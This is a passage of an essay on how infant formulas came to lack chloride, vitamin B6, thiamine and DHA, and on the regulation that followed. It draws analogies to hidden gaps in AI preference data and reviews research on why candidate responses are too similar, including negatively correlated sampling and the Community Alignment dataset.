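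By the time of that hearing, CDC had 134 cases confirmed by blood tests and another 46 babies with matching symptoms but no test. Signorelli and colleagues put the reported American cases, including those in Puerto Rico, at about 150. They cite an estimate that 50,000 infants were exposed to the deficient formulas, including a later Spanish product, so well under 1% became reported cases. Many of the others probably got chloride from solid food or did not stay on the formula for long. After a television programme about the formulas, CDC received more than 3,000 calls and letters and asked over 400 parents for medical records. It found one new confirmed case in the hundred or so sets of records it had reviewed. This makes it less likely that many severe cases were missed, but a baby whose doctor never ordered a blood test could not become a confirmed case.

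The immediate illness was easy to cure. Within seven days of switching to a formula with normal chloride, the babies' symptoms cleared and their laboratory values returned to normal.

### The same fault in Spain

In August 1981, two years after the American recall, the kidney specialist Juan Rodríguez-Soriano examined a four-month-old boy in Bilbao with the same symptoms and blood results. He later identified 29 more cases. All 30 babies had drunk Aptamil-1, a cow's milk formula made by Milupa. It too contained only 2 to 4 mmol/L of chloride, contrary to its product information, and Signorelli and colleagues trace this outbreak as well to the removal of added salt. CDC had described the American cases in *The Lancet*, which is read internationally, but evidently not every manufacturer began testing for chloride as a result.

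The problem also affected children and adults who lived on tube feeding. In Japan, 59 such patients, all severely disabled, switched to two new liquid foods, which turned out to contain 10 mmol/L of chloride or less. About two months later they were losing weight, and 30 of them had low blood chloride.

### What people already knew

Most of the record indicates that chloride's importance was understood before babies fell ill without it. The Academy had published its minimum two years before Syntex changed the recipe, and the industry knew about it. CDC's first report called a lack of chloride a known cause of metabolic alkalosis. Syntex had routinely tested for chloride until three months before it cut the salt. The product information was wrong, but even the 9 mmol/L it claimed was below the recommended 11, so anyone who compared the two published numbers would have had reason to question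 the formula without any laboratory work. Syntex's president agreed, when Representative Albert Gore asked him, that the failure to test after the reformulation had been a mistake.

The chloride minimum was not legally binding. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had last updated its formula rules in 1971, and they set levels for protein, fat and some vitamins and minerals but not for chloride. A House subcommittee referred Syntex to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. The members who dissented cited the lack of a rule, the company's ignorance of the fault, and its cooperation.

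Chloride therefore belongs with the gaps that are known but not checked. Within four months, Syntex both stopped testing for chloride and cut the salt in its recipe, and the person who dropped the test had told no one in charge. Either change would have done little harm without the other.

Chloride had received little attention. People who discussed dietary salt were mostly thinking about sodium, and Porter wrote in 1984 that nobody had yet determined a minimum daily requirement for chloride. Turck, Castenmiller and colleagues (2019), in *Dietary reference values for chloride*, found no blood or urine measure that reliably shows whether a person is getting enough, and no usable studies of how much the body takes in and loses. They set the European reference values for chloride by matching those for sodium, since most people get both from salt. That works for an ordinary diet, but it would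 not reveal a chloride shortage in a product whose sodium comes from something other than salt. This neglect may help explain why a nutritionist could think the chloride test was optional.

Breast milk was also an imperfect standard. Signorelli and colleagues found reports of five breastfed boys with signs of the same deficiency. Their mothers' milk contained very little chloride, and the boys recovered on commercial formula.

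### Did the harm last?

Researchers followed the American children for about ten years, and their findings conflict, even among three small studies in the 2020 review. Hellerstein's group tested ten children and found no abnormal IQ scores, though three behaved in ways that might interfere with schoolwork. Chutorian's group found some cognitive deficits among 22 children. Kaleita's group tested 13 children four to nine years after their illness, and the children scored in the average range for intelligence.

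The best evidence of harm comes from Willoughby's studies. Among about twenty children who had been ill, those who had been fed only the formula for longest had the lowest cognitive scores at ages two and four. A summary of the age-two work on Grantome, a database of research grants, gives an inverse correlation of 0.55 for 21 children. With so few children, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.8. Slow development could also be partly a cause of the longer time on formula alone, because a baby who was developing slowly for some other reason might have started solid food later.

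Those children had come to researchers' attention because they were ill. In *Population-based study of the developmental outcome of children exposed to chloride-deficient infant formula*, Willoughby, Graubard and colleagues looked for a more representative group. They wrote to the homes of 3,639 first- and second-graders in a southern county and received 2,329 replies, 56 of which reported using a deficient formula. According to the grant summary, the exposed children scored lower on a general measure of cognition.

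Malloy, Graubard and colleagues (1991), in *Hypochloremic metabolic alkalosis from ingestion of a chloride-deficient infant formula*, studied, at ages nine and ten, 35 of the 141 children whose alkalosis had been reported to CDC. The study compared these children with 32 who had drunk the same formulas without reported alkalosis and 61 who had drunk soy formulas with enough chloride. In CDC's summary, the children appeared to have recovered from their early growth failure and to have normal cognitive development, but they remained at potential risk of weakness in expressive language. *Exposure to a chloride-deficient formula during infancy* covers exposed children with no documented alkalosis, 171 of them by the 2020 review's count. They did as well as the comparison group on tests of IQ, naming and verbal fluency, and their IQ was not significantly related to how long they had been on the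 formula. The paper warns against applying this result to children who had documented alkalosis.

Signorelli and colleagues found no clear evidence of lasting cognitive deficits in these reports. They add that no one studied the question after 1991 or ever followed up the Spanish children. Abrams, Brenna and colleagues (2026), in *Food and Drug Administration Expert Panel on Infant Formula “Operation Stork Speed”*, state in a single sentence that researchers found after-effects at two to four years and again at nine to ten.

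The first half of that sentence fits Willoughby's results. The second half is too strong if it refers to general intelligence, but defensible if it refers to the possible language weakness. The 2020 review omits that weakness and reports only the comparison between the 35 children and the 32 who had drunk the same formulas. Those two groups would also look alike if the formula had harmed both. Malloy's study was also too small to rule out a modest effect. With groups of 35 and 61 and the usual spread of IQ scores, a true difference of four points would fail to reach statistical significance about three times in four. Most likely, the illness delayed development and most children had caught up by the age of ten, but a small lasting effect remains possible.

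### What the law then required

When a House subcommittee held a hearing on the case on 1 November 1979, three months after the recall began, people were still finding the formulas on shop shelves. Government investigators had found 132 cans in a spot check. The FDA had intended Syntex to contact every customer and had planned to check a tenth of them itself. Its San Francisco office misread the instruction, so Syntex carried out only the 10% check, and the FDA made no checks of its own until a week before the hearing.

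Congress responded with the Infant Formula Act, which President Carter signed on 26 September 1980. The Act required manufacturers to keep distribution records for up to two years, so that they could trace what they had sold, and to let inspectors copy the records. A manufacturer that began a recall had to follow federal requirements and report on its progress at least every 14 days, and the government had to review that progress at least every 15 days. The Act did not give the FDA power to order a recall.

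Manufacturers must also give the government 90 days' notice before making a new formula, and must notify it before selling one whose recipe or processing has changed in a way that might affect its nutrients. They do not have to wait for approval, and they decide for themselves whether a change might matter. Leaving that decision to the manufacturer is a weakness, because Syntex had not thought its own change dangerous. Once a formula is on the market, the company must report promptly if it has reason to believe that the product lacks a required nutrient. Its knowledge legally includes what a careful company would have found out, so under this standard Syntex might not have been able to excuse itself by describing the physician's call of 2 July as an inquiry.

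Manufacturers must test formula even when nobody suspects a problem. The Act left the details to regulations, which the FDA issued in April 1982. They bar a manufacturer from shipping formula until its own laboratory results show that certain nutrients are present at the required levels. Previously, a company could ship as soon as it finished processing. The regulations still let each company design its own quality control system, and consumer groups sued the FDA in December 1982, arguing that the regulations fell short of what Congress had ordered. Congress amended the Act in 1986 to strengthen the requirements for quality control, manufacturing practice and oversight, and the FDA issued new rules on recalls in 1989 and on records in 1991. A later section considers these requirements as a model for checking feedback data.

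Congress wrote the list of nutrients to test for into the Act because regulators might have taken a year or two to produce one. The list follows the Academy's 1976 recommendations and sets a minimum for every nutrient and a maximum for some. The range for chloride is 11 to 29 mmol/L in standard-strength formula. It is illegal to sell a formula that does not meet these requirements.

The House committee behind the bill wrote in its report that the bill covered the nutrients "which we now know are necessary" but not those that researchers might later find essential. Gore told the senators that scientists had identified some 400 substances in breast milk, and that the best formulas contained a couple of dozen of them. The bill let the health secretary add nutrients to the list by regulation, and the government has used that power sparingly. It added selenium in 2015, but most of the requirements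 have not changed since 1985.

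## Thiamine, vitamin B6 and DHA: three other ways a nutrient went missing

Before the chloride case, in the early 1950s, a manufacturing fault left one American formula with too little vitamin B6, and infants who drank it had convulsions. In 2003, a soy formula went on sale in Israel without thiamine (vitamin B1), and some children who had seemed healthy while drinking it had trouble with language and movement at five or six. Until 2001, American formulas lacked two fatty acids that the brain uses, although babies fed these formulas grew as well as breastfed babies. The harm was harder to notice in each case than in the one before, and it is still uncertain how much harm the lack of fatty acids did.

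### Vitamin B6 in the early 1950s

The deficient American formula contained about 60 micrograms of vitamin B6 per litre, which gave a baby about 50 micrograms a day. A European Food Safety Authority panel recounts the episode in *Dietary Reference Values for vitamin B6* (2016). It estimates that breast milk contains 130 micrograms per litre on average and that a baby drinks about 0.8 litres a day, so a breastfed baby gets roughly 100 micrograms a day, twice as much as these infants did. The formula-fed infants became extremely irritable, failed to thrive, developed anaemia and had seizures. The panel attributes the shortage to an "improper manufacturing procedure".

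More than 100 enzymes depend on the active forms of vitamin B6. One of them makes GABA, a chemical that makes nerve cells less active. A baby who makes too little GABA can have seizures, and a shortage of the vitamin also lets by-products of the amino acid tryptophan build up in the brain, which makes seizures even more likely. Another enzyme starts the production of haem, the part of haemoglobin that carries oxygen, so a deficient baby's red blood cells are small and pale.

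Two later findings support the link between the vitamin and the seizures. One infant with convulsions had 15 nanomoles of the vitamin's main active form per litre of blood plasma, half the level the panel treats as adequate. In a controlled experiment, women who ate only 50 micrograms of the vitamin a day, when they needed about 1,300, showed abnormal electrical activity in the brain. The experiment confirms that a severe shortage disturbs the brain, but it doesn't establish how much a baby needs.

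The formula did contain vitamin B6, so a test for its presence would have found nothing wrong. Somebody had to measure the amount and compare it with an adequate amount, which breast milk indicates only roughly. The panel's average comes from two studies of 37 women in total. Milk contains less vitamin B6 in the first week or two after birth, and the level also depends on the mother's diet.

AI labels could have the same kind of fault. Suppose people choose the plainly worded answer over the technical one in 80% of pairs where both are correct, and a judge model does so in 60%. The judge would pass a test that checked only whether it favored plain wording, but training on its labels would push a model toward plain writing much more weakly than training on people's labels would.

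### A soy formula without thiamine

The Israeli formula of 2003 left the factory without thiamine by mistake, according to Measelle, Baldwin and colleagues (2021), in *Thiamine supplementation holds neurocognitive benefits for breastfed infants during the first year of life*. Scientists had isolated thiamine in 1926 and synthesised it in 1935, and the United States and Canada began adding it to flour soon afterwards. An accurate measurement of the finished powder would have exposed the omission. Since the product reached the shops, the maker must have skipped that measurement or got it wrong, unless somebody ignored the result. Like the chloride shortage, this was a failure to check properly for a nutrient already known to be essential.

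Cells use thiamine to release energy from glucose, and the brain needs a lot of that energy. The body keeps only a small reserve of thiamine. Without an adequate supply, it runs out in a couple of weeks, according to *Pediatric thiamine deficiency disorders in high‐income countries between 2000 and 2020* (Rakotoambinina, Hiffler and Gomes, 2021). Newborns have some protection because they accumulate thiamine in the womb, but their levels fall quickly by the third month. A baby could therefore start on a deficient formula and look well for a while.

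Smith and Hess (2021), in *Infantile thiamine deficiency in South and Southeast Asia*, describe the early signs in the Israeli infants as non-specific. They also describe thiamine deficiency, which can affect the heart, nerves, breathing and digestion, as easy to confuse with other conditions. Infants who received thiamine early recovered, but those treated late had lasting deficits.

A laboratory can test for thiamine deficiency by measuring how fast an enzyme in the patient's red blood cells works, adding the active form of thiamine, and measuring again. If the enzyme speeds up by more than 25%, the patient is at high risk of deficiency. The test can reveal a shortage only of the vitamin that someone thought to add.

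Thiamine was discovered through a cruder version of the same experiment, before anyone knew what was missing. In the late nineteenth century, the Dutch medical officer Christiaan Eijkman was in the East Indies looking for the cause of beriberi, which causes weakness, numbness and heart failure. Chickens fed on polished white rice developed a similar nerve disease and recovered when they went back to brown rice. Polishing removes the bran, so something in the bran had to be protecting them. Researchers took decades to identify it, but long before that they could prevent the disease in chickens by restoring the bran.

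This is encouraging for anyone looking for an unidentified gap in AI feedback. A developer can put a batch of human labels back into training and see what changes, without first deciding what the labels contain. But Eijkman's chickens were visibly ill, so he knew when they had recovered, and the rice he compared differed only in the bran. Human and AI labels may differ in many ways at once, and a model that lacks something may show no recognisable symptom.

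A badly chosen comparison can also hide a deficiency, as a Cambodian thiamine study described by Smith and Hess shows. Infants with signs of beriberi had 48 nanomoles of active thiamine per litre of blood and infants without signs had 56, a difference too small to tell the two groups apart. American infants had 132. Comparing only the two Cambodian groups would have suggested that thiamine was not the problem, when nearly all of those infants were short of it. A developer who compares two AI judges and finds that they agree can likewise miss something that both lack.

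### Children who had shown no symptoms

Some of the Israeli infants died. Dhir, Tarasenko and colleagues (2019), in *Neurological, Psychiatric, and Biochemical Aspects of Thiamine Deficiency in Children and Adults*, give a death rate of 36% for one severely affected group, not for everyone who drank the formula. Across six reports, Rakotoambinina and colleagues counted 91 children whom specialist clinics followed up after early exposure to formula without thiamine. The children's lasting problems were mostly brain damage, epilepsy and language disorders.

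Other infants drank the formula without any obvious sign of deficiency, but when researchers examined some of them at five to six years old, they were behind in both language and movement. Dhir and colleagues report motor difficulties in more than half of the exposed preschool children, against fewer than one in ten of the comparison group. Other work found learning difficulties and problems with both large and fine movements. The language research looked at how well the children could build and understand sentences and retrieve words.

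The gap in motor difficulties is so wide that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with only 30 children in each group, if the true rates were 50% and 10%, the difference would be statistically significant more than nine times in ten. Selection bias is a more serious worry, because parents knew by then that the formula had been defective, and those whose children were struggling may have been keener to enrol them. This could inflate the difference, although the bias would have to be strong to account for all of it.

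An experiment in Cambodia gives some independent support. Measelle and colleagues gave breastfeeding mothers different doses of thiamine or a placebo, and tested their babies' development. *A fresh look at thiamine deficiency* (Bourassa, Bergeron and Brown, 2021) summarises the results. Babies whose mothers took the largest dose, 10 milligrams a day, did best on some cognitive tests, but their advantage disappeared after the supplements stopped. The amount of thiamine in a mother's milk two weeks after birth, before she took any supplement, also predicted her baby's scores up to the age of one. Shortages too mild to cause illness can evidently affect development, though it is less clear whether the effects last. The Israeli infants are a more extreme case, because their formula contained practically no thiamine.

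If these findings are right, counting sick babies greatly understated the harm. Researchers could find the children without symptoms only because other babies had become seriously ill, which led to the discovery that the formula was defective. If the formula had contained just enough thiamine to prevent obvious illness, doctors would have seen some children with language difficulties, which are common anyway, and had little reason to ask what they had drunk as babies.

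### DHA and ARA before 2001

Docosahexaenoic acid (DHA), an omega-3, and arachidonic acid (ARA), an omega-6, are fatty acids that form part of the brain and the rest of the nervous system. Commercial vegetable oils contain neither, and until 2001 American infant formulas contained only their precursors, so formula-fed babies had to make DHA from alpha-linolenic acid and ARA from linoleic acid.

Babies can do this, but perhaps not fast enough. The brain takes up DHA increasingly quickly in the last third of pregnancy, and uptake slows only at around the age of two, so demand is high during the months when a baby depends on milk. The two conversions also share the same enzymes, so a formula with a lot of linoleic acid can limit DHA production. The concern was greatest for very premature babies, who miss some of the DHA they would have received in the womb.

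No one had made a manufacturing error or skipped a test here. Abrams and colleagues, the panel whose review the FDA commissioned in 2025, explain that neither fatty acid had a pure source safe enough for babies until the 1990s. Early animal experiments had also directed attention elsewhere. Animals fed no polyunsaturated fat developed skin lesions, drank excessively and stopped growing, and omega-6 fats relieved these symptoms best. Linoleic acid, an omega-6 fat, was cheap and plentiful, and it became known as "the essential fatty acid". It is still the only fatty acid for which American rules set a minimum.

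Later experiments cast doubt on that title. Mice raised for ten generations with ARA and DHA as their only polyunsaturated fats showed no overt symptoms and had normal brain development. The skin needs linoleic acid, but an animal that eats ARA can make enough of it. Researchers had identified the essential fat by looking at skin and growth, which omega-6 fats support, so they were unlikely to notice what omega-3 fats do for the brain.

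The main evidence that babies were missing something comes from four randomised trials at a single laboratory, published between 1998 and 2005, with 15 to 40 infants per group. The researchers measured how sharply the babies could see at one year old, using electrodes that record the brain's response to patterns of varying fineness. Babies who had received DHA and ARA for longer saw better, whether the fatty acids came from formula or breast milk. Studies of monkeys and other primates gave similar results.

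These trials are suggestive but small. A trial with 15 babies in each group can reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, and one with 40 a difference of about 0.6. Small studies that do find an effect therefore tend to exaggerate it. The pattern across the four trials also depends partly on how long mothers breastfed, which researchers don't assign at random, and mothers who breastfeed for longer may differ in other ways. The formulas contained both fatty acids, so the results don't separate their effects. The babies were only a year old, and a lead in visual development at that age could disappear later, as the benefit of thiamine did in Cambodia.

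Abrams and colleagues call the evidence strong, but they describe only trials that favoured the added fatty acids, so their account doesn't show how often other trials found no benefit. One panel member has also received honoraria or travel funds from a trade organisation for omega-3 producers. The case for adding DHA is therefore reasonable but not settled. It is weaker than the case that thiamine or chloride is necessary, because a baby who lacks either of those nutrients becomes ill and recovers when it is restored.

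### Why growth did not show the difference

Babies on the older formulas gained weight and length at least as well as breastfed babies, because the formulas supplied the energy, protein, minerals and omega-6 fat that babies need to grow. If DHA matters in the way its supporters believe, a shortage would affect how well nerve cells work without slowing growth, so weighing and measuring babies would not reveal it. A larger trial, with ten thousand babies in each group, would only have made researchers more confident that the two groups grew equally well.

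Researchers decided to test babies' eyesight after comparing the composition of formula and breast milk. They knew that the brain accumulates DHA early in life and that formula contained none, and they doubted that babies could make enough. They then looked for an outcome that a shortage might affect. Without the comparison, they would have had no particular reason to attach electrodes to healthy, growing babies.

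Growth remains central to how the United States judges a formula. The FDA's 2014 rule was meant to ensure that formulas for healthy babies are safe and "support healthy growth" (Food Safety News, 2014). This requirement is sensible. Poor growth would probably have given some warning of the vitamin B6 and chloride shortages, since both caused babies to stop thriving. The problem is treating normal growth as evidence that nothing is missing.

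More growth isn't always better, either. After the first six to eight weeks, formula-fed babies often gain weight faster than breastfed ones, and rapid weight gain in infancy is associated with later obesity. Protein may be part of the reason formula-fed babies gain faster. American rules allow formula to contain 1.8 to 4.5 grams per 100 kilocalories, while human milk contains 1.1 to 1.4. In trials, babies on formula with 1.77 grams grew much as breastfed babies do, and babies on 2.9 grams gained weight faster, so anyone judging the two formulas by weight gain alone would have picked the one with more protein.

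Lactose is the only carbohydrate in human milk that babies use for energy, but 59% of powdered formulas sold in the United States contain glucose polymers such as corn syrup solids. Clinical trials generally found that babies grew normally on formulas with less lactose. According to Abrams and colleagues, the formula industry paid for all of these trials, and none measured behaviour, metabolism or obesity. A study of more than 15,000 infants in a Californian nutrition programme later found a 10% higher risk of obesity at ages two and four among those given corn syrup formulas. Parents chose the formulas themselves, so some other difference between the families could explain the result. The growth trials can't settle the question because they didn't measure obesity.

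Someone thinking only about growth might see no need for the oligosaccharides in human milk. Milk contains roughly 200 of these complex sugars, which together are its third most abundant component after lactose and fat. Babies can't digest them, but the sugars appear to feed useful gut bacteria and help protect against infection, and they may contribute to brain development. Some manufacturers now add one or two of them to formula, but American rules require none.

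As a measure of AI feedback, a win rate has some of the same weaknesses as a growth chart. It tends to rise when answers get longer, much as weight rises with extra protein. But a win rate can reflect more than a growth chart does, because a person comparing two answers may react to any difference between them, including one that nobody has named, while a scale measures only weight. The parallel is therefore closest when the answers are compared by an AI judge with the same blind spots as the AI that gave the feedback.

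A language model may also be able to fill a gap in its feedback with what it learned in pretraining, much as a baby fed the older formulas could make some DHA from its precursors. Researchers knew the pathway for making DHA but still disagreed about whether it was fast enough. For most human preferences, nobody knows how much a model has already learned in pretraining.

### The nutrient list in 2026

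Selenium joined the federal list of required nutrients in 2015, 35 years after Congress created the list, but DHA and ARA did not. When the expert panel met in June 2025, formula makers had been allowed to add DHA and ARA for more than two decades but did not have to. Many other countries had already set required levels. There is broad international agreement on how much DHA formula should contain, but less on ARA, which is also expensive. The American panel favoured requiring both.

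The panel was part of Operation Stork Speed, which the government launched on 18 March 2025, partly in response to the formula shortages of 2022. The operation includes more testing for contaminants and what FDA's *Operation Stork Speed* calls the first comprehensive review of formula nutrients since 1998. The agency began that review in May 2025 with a public request for data and published a proposed rule on 2 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *FDA Proposes Significant Changes to Infant Formula Nutrient Requirements* (2026), the proposal covers eight of the 30 required nutrients and would change the limits for four of them.

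| Nutrient, in micrograms per 100 kilocalories | Current range | Proposed range |
|---|---|---|
| Iodine | 5–75 | 15–50 |
| Vitamin A | 75–225 | 70–120 |
| Vitamin D | 1–2.5 | 2–3 |
| Manganese | at least 5, no maximum | 1–50 |

Several of these changes deal with excess. Manganese has never had an upper limit in American formula, and the FDA now wants one because too much may harm the developing brain. Soy contains more manganese than other protein sources, so the limit may be hardest to meet in soy formulas. A substitute can add unwanted substances as well as leave out useful ones. The original list offered limited protection against this because it set maximums for only some nutrients. The FDA also reviewed chloride, selenium, sodium and potassium, and would keep their current limits.

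The proposal would not add any nutrient to the list. EconoTimes' *FDA Proposes First Phase of Infant Formula Nutrient Review, First Since 1998* (2026) reports that the FDA is asking whether a future rule should require DHA, ARA and L-carnitine, a compound that cells use to burn fat. Comments are open until 2 March 2027. The FDA will issue two more proposals, on dates it has not announced, before combining everything in a final rule. Manufacturers would have three years to comply after that rule took effect. Even if the FDA decides to require DHA, manufacturers probably wouldn't have to add it before 2030, nearly thirty years after the agency first allowed it in formula.

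## Preferences that cannot be recorded because the candidate responses are too alike

Breast milk contained the nutrients that deficient infant formulas lacked, so comparing the two could reveal what was missing. Comparing AI labels with human labels is less dependable, because people can choose only between the answers they see. If a model wrote those answers and they all take the same approach, the human labels may lack the same information as the AI labels.

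Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how often candidate responses are too alike for raters to express a preference. In their example, a user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one about how healing takes time. If every candidate reply is secular, a devout rater can only pick the best secular one, and the dataset records a preference about something else, such as wording.

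The reward model's formula shows why collecting more labels doesn't help. Suppose a reply's score is s = w·x + r, where x is 1 if the reply offers religious comfort and 0 if it doesn't, w is how much raters value that comfort, and r covers everything else. Training uses only the difference between two scores:

s(A) − s(B) = w·(x(A) − x(B)) + r(A) − r(B).

When both replies are secular, x is 0 for each, so w has no effect on the comparison. Every value of w then fits the label equally well, whether the rater is a religious believer, an atheist or GPT-4. In Movva and colleagues' terms, the preference is not measurable.

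### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

Zhang and colleagues began with an exploratory study of about 200 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants judged prepared answers to everyday prompts, and could describe their own if none suited them. Their preferences varied most along two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, which favour reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

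For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each country. The researchers prepared 60 prompts, including requests for productivity tips and for help talking to one's mother. Each participant saw 20 of them, with four short answers to each. The researchers picked three of the answers by hand, one from each end of a value dimension and one balanced. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. About 70% of the prompts used one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. A person's position on each dimension was the average of their scores on it.

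In every country, people's scores spread widely around the middle. The countries looked similar to one another, perhaps because the prompts were about everyday matters rather than God or abortion.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers, and let them answer freely. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one and picked the more secular-rational or more self-expressive of the two. It was right on 80% to 91% of the hand-picked answers, depending on language and dimension. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner, and they matched only 41% of the human scores. The scores leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some shifted towards traditional and survival values.

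The 41% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. To calculate it, the researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. They left out every choice of the default Llama answer. Participants picked that answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Picking at random would give 25%, so many people were content with what a model says by default.

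Leaving those choices out also bases each person's score on very few answers. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, an American saw about seven prompts for each and chose a hand-picked answer to about three of them. Someone who chose among the hand-picked answers at random, three times per dimension, would score at or above the midpoint on both dimensions about 40% of the time. If the lowest model scores were near the midpoint, people with no stable preferences could have produced a figure close to 41%. People do differ in their values, but the 41% figure is a poor measure of how many of them the models leave out.

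The better evidence comes from sets of four sampled answers, since raters usually see no more than four. According to the paper's summary, in 60% to 80% of cases a model's four answers included none that expressed traditional values or none that expressed survival values. The paper's averages across models show traditional values in only 15% of sets and survival values in 30%. When GPT-4o was sampled four times on "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", every answer opened with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind, so a rater who wanted a firm push back to work would not have found one.

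### Why a higher temperature does not help

Raising the temperature is the usual way to make a model's output more varied. The model picks each token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the score it gives that token and T is the temperature, so a higher T brings the probabilities closer together. Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which is already high, and found no consistent link between temperature and the range of values expressed when they compared this with lower settings. The randomness applies to one token at a time, so a model can change its wording and still make the same point.

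Some leanings are also too strong for any usable temperature to overcome. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on prompts for which every option should have been equally likely, and they gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some of these prompts, the favoured option's z was more than 14 above its rival's. A gap of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to one at a temperature of 1, and still about 1,100 to one at a temperature of 2.

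Sampling more answers at the same temperature is inefficient. If 4% of a model's answers express traditional values, four independent samples have a 15% chance (1 − 0.96⁴) of including at least one such answer, which matches the average Zhang and colleagues observed. Raising that chance to 60% would take 23 answers per prompt, more than a rater could sensibly compare. The chance of sampling such an answer also varies by prompt, and on some prompts it may be close to zero.

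A developer could sample from several models instead, but different models tend to give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the similarity between these lists. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Within a single model, the average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Even at a temperature of 2, with a sampling method intended to increase variety, 61% of answer pairs exceeded 0.8.

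*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) argues that 0.8 is a misleading threshold. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ, as when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Using the original models' answers, the paper found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas scored above 0.8. The pairs in Jiang's study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real uniformity remains, but less than the original comparison suggested.

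Nobody has yet shown how much people's own answers to these prompts vary. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot, but left it out of their comparison because they suspected that AI had written most of the supposedly human answers. They found that newer models still give similar answers. When they asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river.

This objection has less force against Zhang and colleagues, who classified answers by the values they expressed rather than by overall similarity. But their comparison has a related weakness, because the survey participants chose from answers designed to differ, while the models wrote their own. People writing their own answers might also have been more alike than their choices suggest. Uniformity is also not inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that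 models that learn by imitating examples can end up less or more varied than those examples, depending on the model and dataset.

### Asking for four different answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely among the candidates. They use a single prompt that asks a model to write four responses representing diverse values. The model writes all four in one go, so it can make each one differ from those before it. It can't do this when sampling independently, because it writes each response without seeing the others.

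The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither. On the procrastination prompt, GPT-4o now suggested spending just five minutes on the task in one answer and defended slowing down and enjoying a conversation in another. The models could evidently already write such answers but rarely did so by default.

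The researchers then tested whether more varied candidates make a preference easier to learn. They used prompts from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people talked with models about their values. PRISM's candidate responses came from 21 models, and the researchers call it the most diverse open preference dataset before their own. They compared these responses with two new sets from Llama 3.3 70B, one sampled independently and one sampled with negative correlation. GPT-4o replaced the human raters and always chose the response that best fitted a target, such as traditional values, so the preference was known and consistent, and only the candidates changed.

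They tried four training methods on two Llama models. Prompting put ten examples of preferred answers in the model's instructions. Fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the preferred answers. The other two methods started from the fine-tuned model and added either DPO or GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. GPT-4o then judged how often the adapted model's answers fitted the target value better than the original model's, with 50% meaning no change. These are the results for the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B:

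| Target value and method | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional: prompting | 49% | 51% | 53% |
| Traditional: fine-tuning | 50% | 56% | 70% |
| Traditional: with DPO | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Traditional: with GRPO | 51% | 58% | 83% |
| Survival: prompting | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| Survival: fine-tuning | 47% | 61% | 74% |
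| Survival: with DPO | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Survival: with GRPO | 49% | 65% | 80% |

When the candidate responses were independent samples from one model, a rater who always preferred traditional answers had almost no effect on the trained model. When a set of responses contained no real difference, GPT-4o's scores tied and the researchers picked a winner arbitrarily, so those records added noise. Sampling from 21 models helped a little, but giving one model a better instruction helped much more.

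Prompting the smaller model towards survival values worked worse with the negatively correlated candidates than with PRISM's originals, and both left it below 50%, although the paper describes the improvement as holding for every method and value. Gains were also modest for secular-rational values, where the larger Llama model reached only 55% to 64%, perhaps because it already leaned towards them. Self-expression values could be learned to some extent from one model's independent samples. DPO raised the smaller model to 68% with these, compared with 96% with the negatively correlated candidates.

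The GRPO results are harder to interpret. Some models collapsed during training, at one point answering "no" to almost everything, so the researchers adjusted the penalty for drifting from the starting model. For survival values, they used a weaker penalty with the negatively correlated candidates, which left those models freer to change. The DPO runs in the table used one penalty setting throughout and show a similar gap, so the candidates probably account for most of the difference.

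GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results. This matters less here because the experiment tested whether training could pass on the judge's preference, even a flawed version of "traditional". It would matter more if someone took the results as proof that people with traditional values would like the trained models. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, the judge scored 86% for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival one.

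### A dataset with more varied candidates

The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so others can see where raters disagree. About 115 people labelled Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data, with one person per prompt. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that the released records don't identify who gave which label.

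Raters can be unrepresentative even when the candidate responses are varied. Every rater needed some English, because the instructions were in English. People over 55 struggled with the software and sometimes needed help by video call. Among the Indian raters, 69% were men. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

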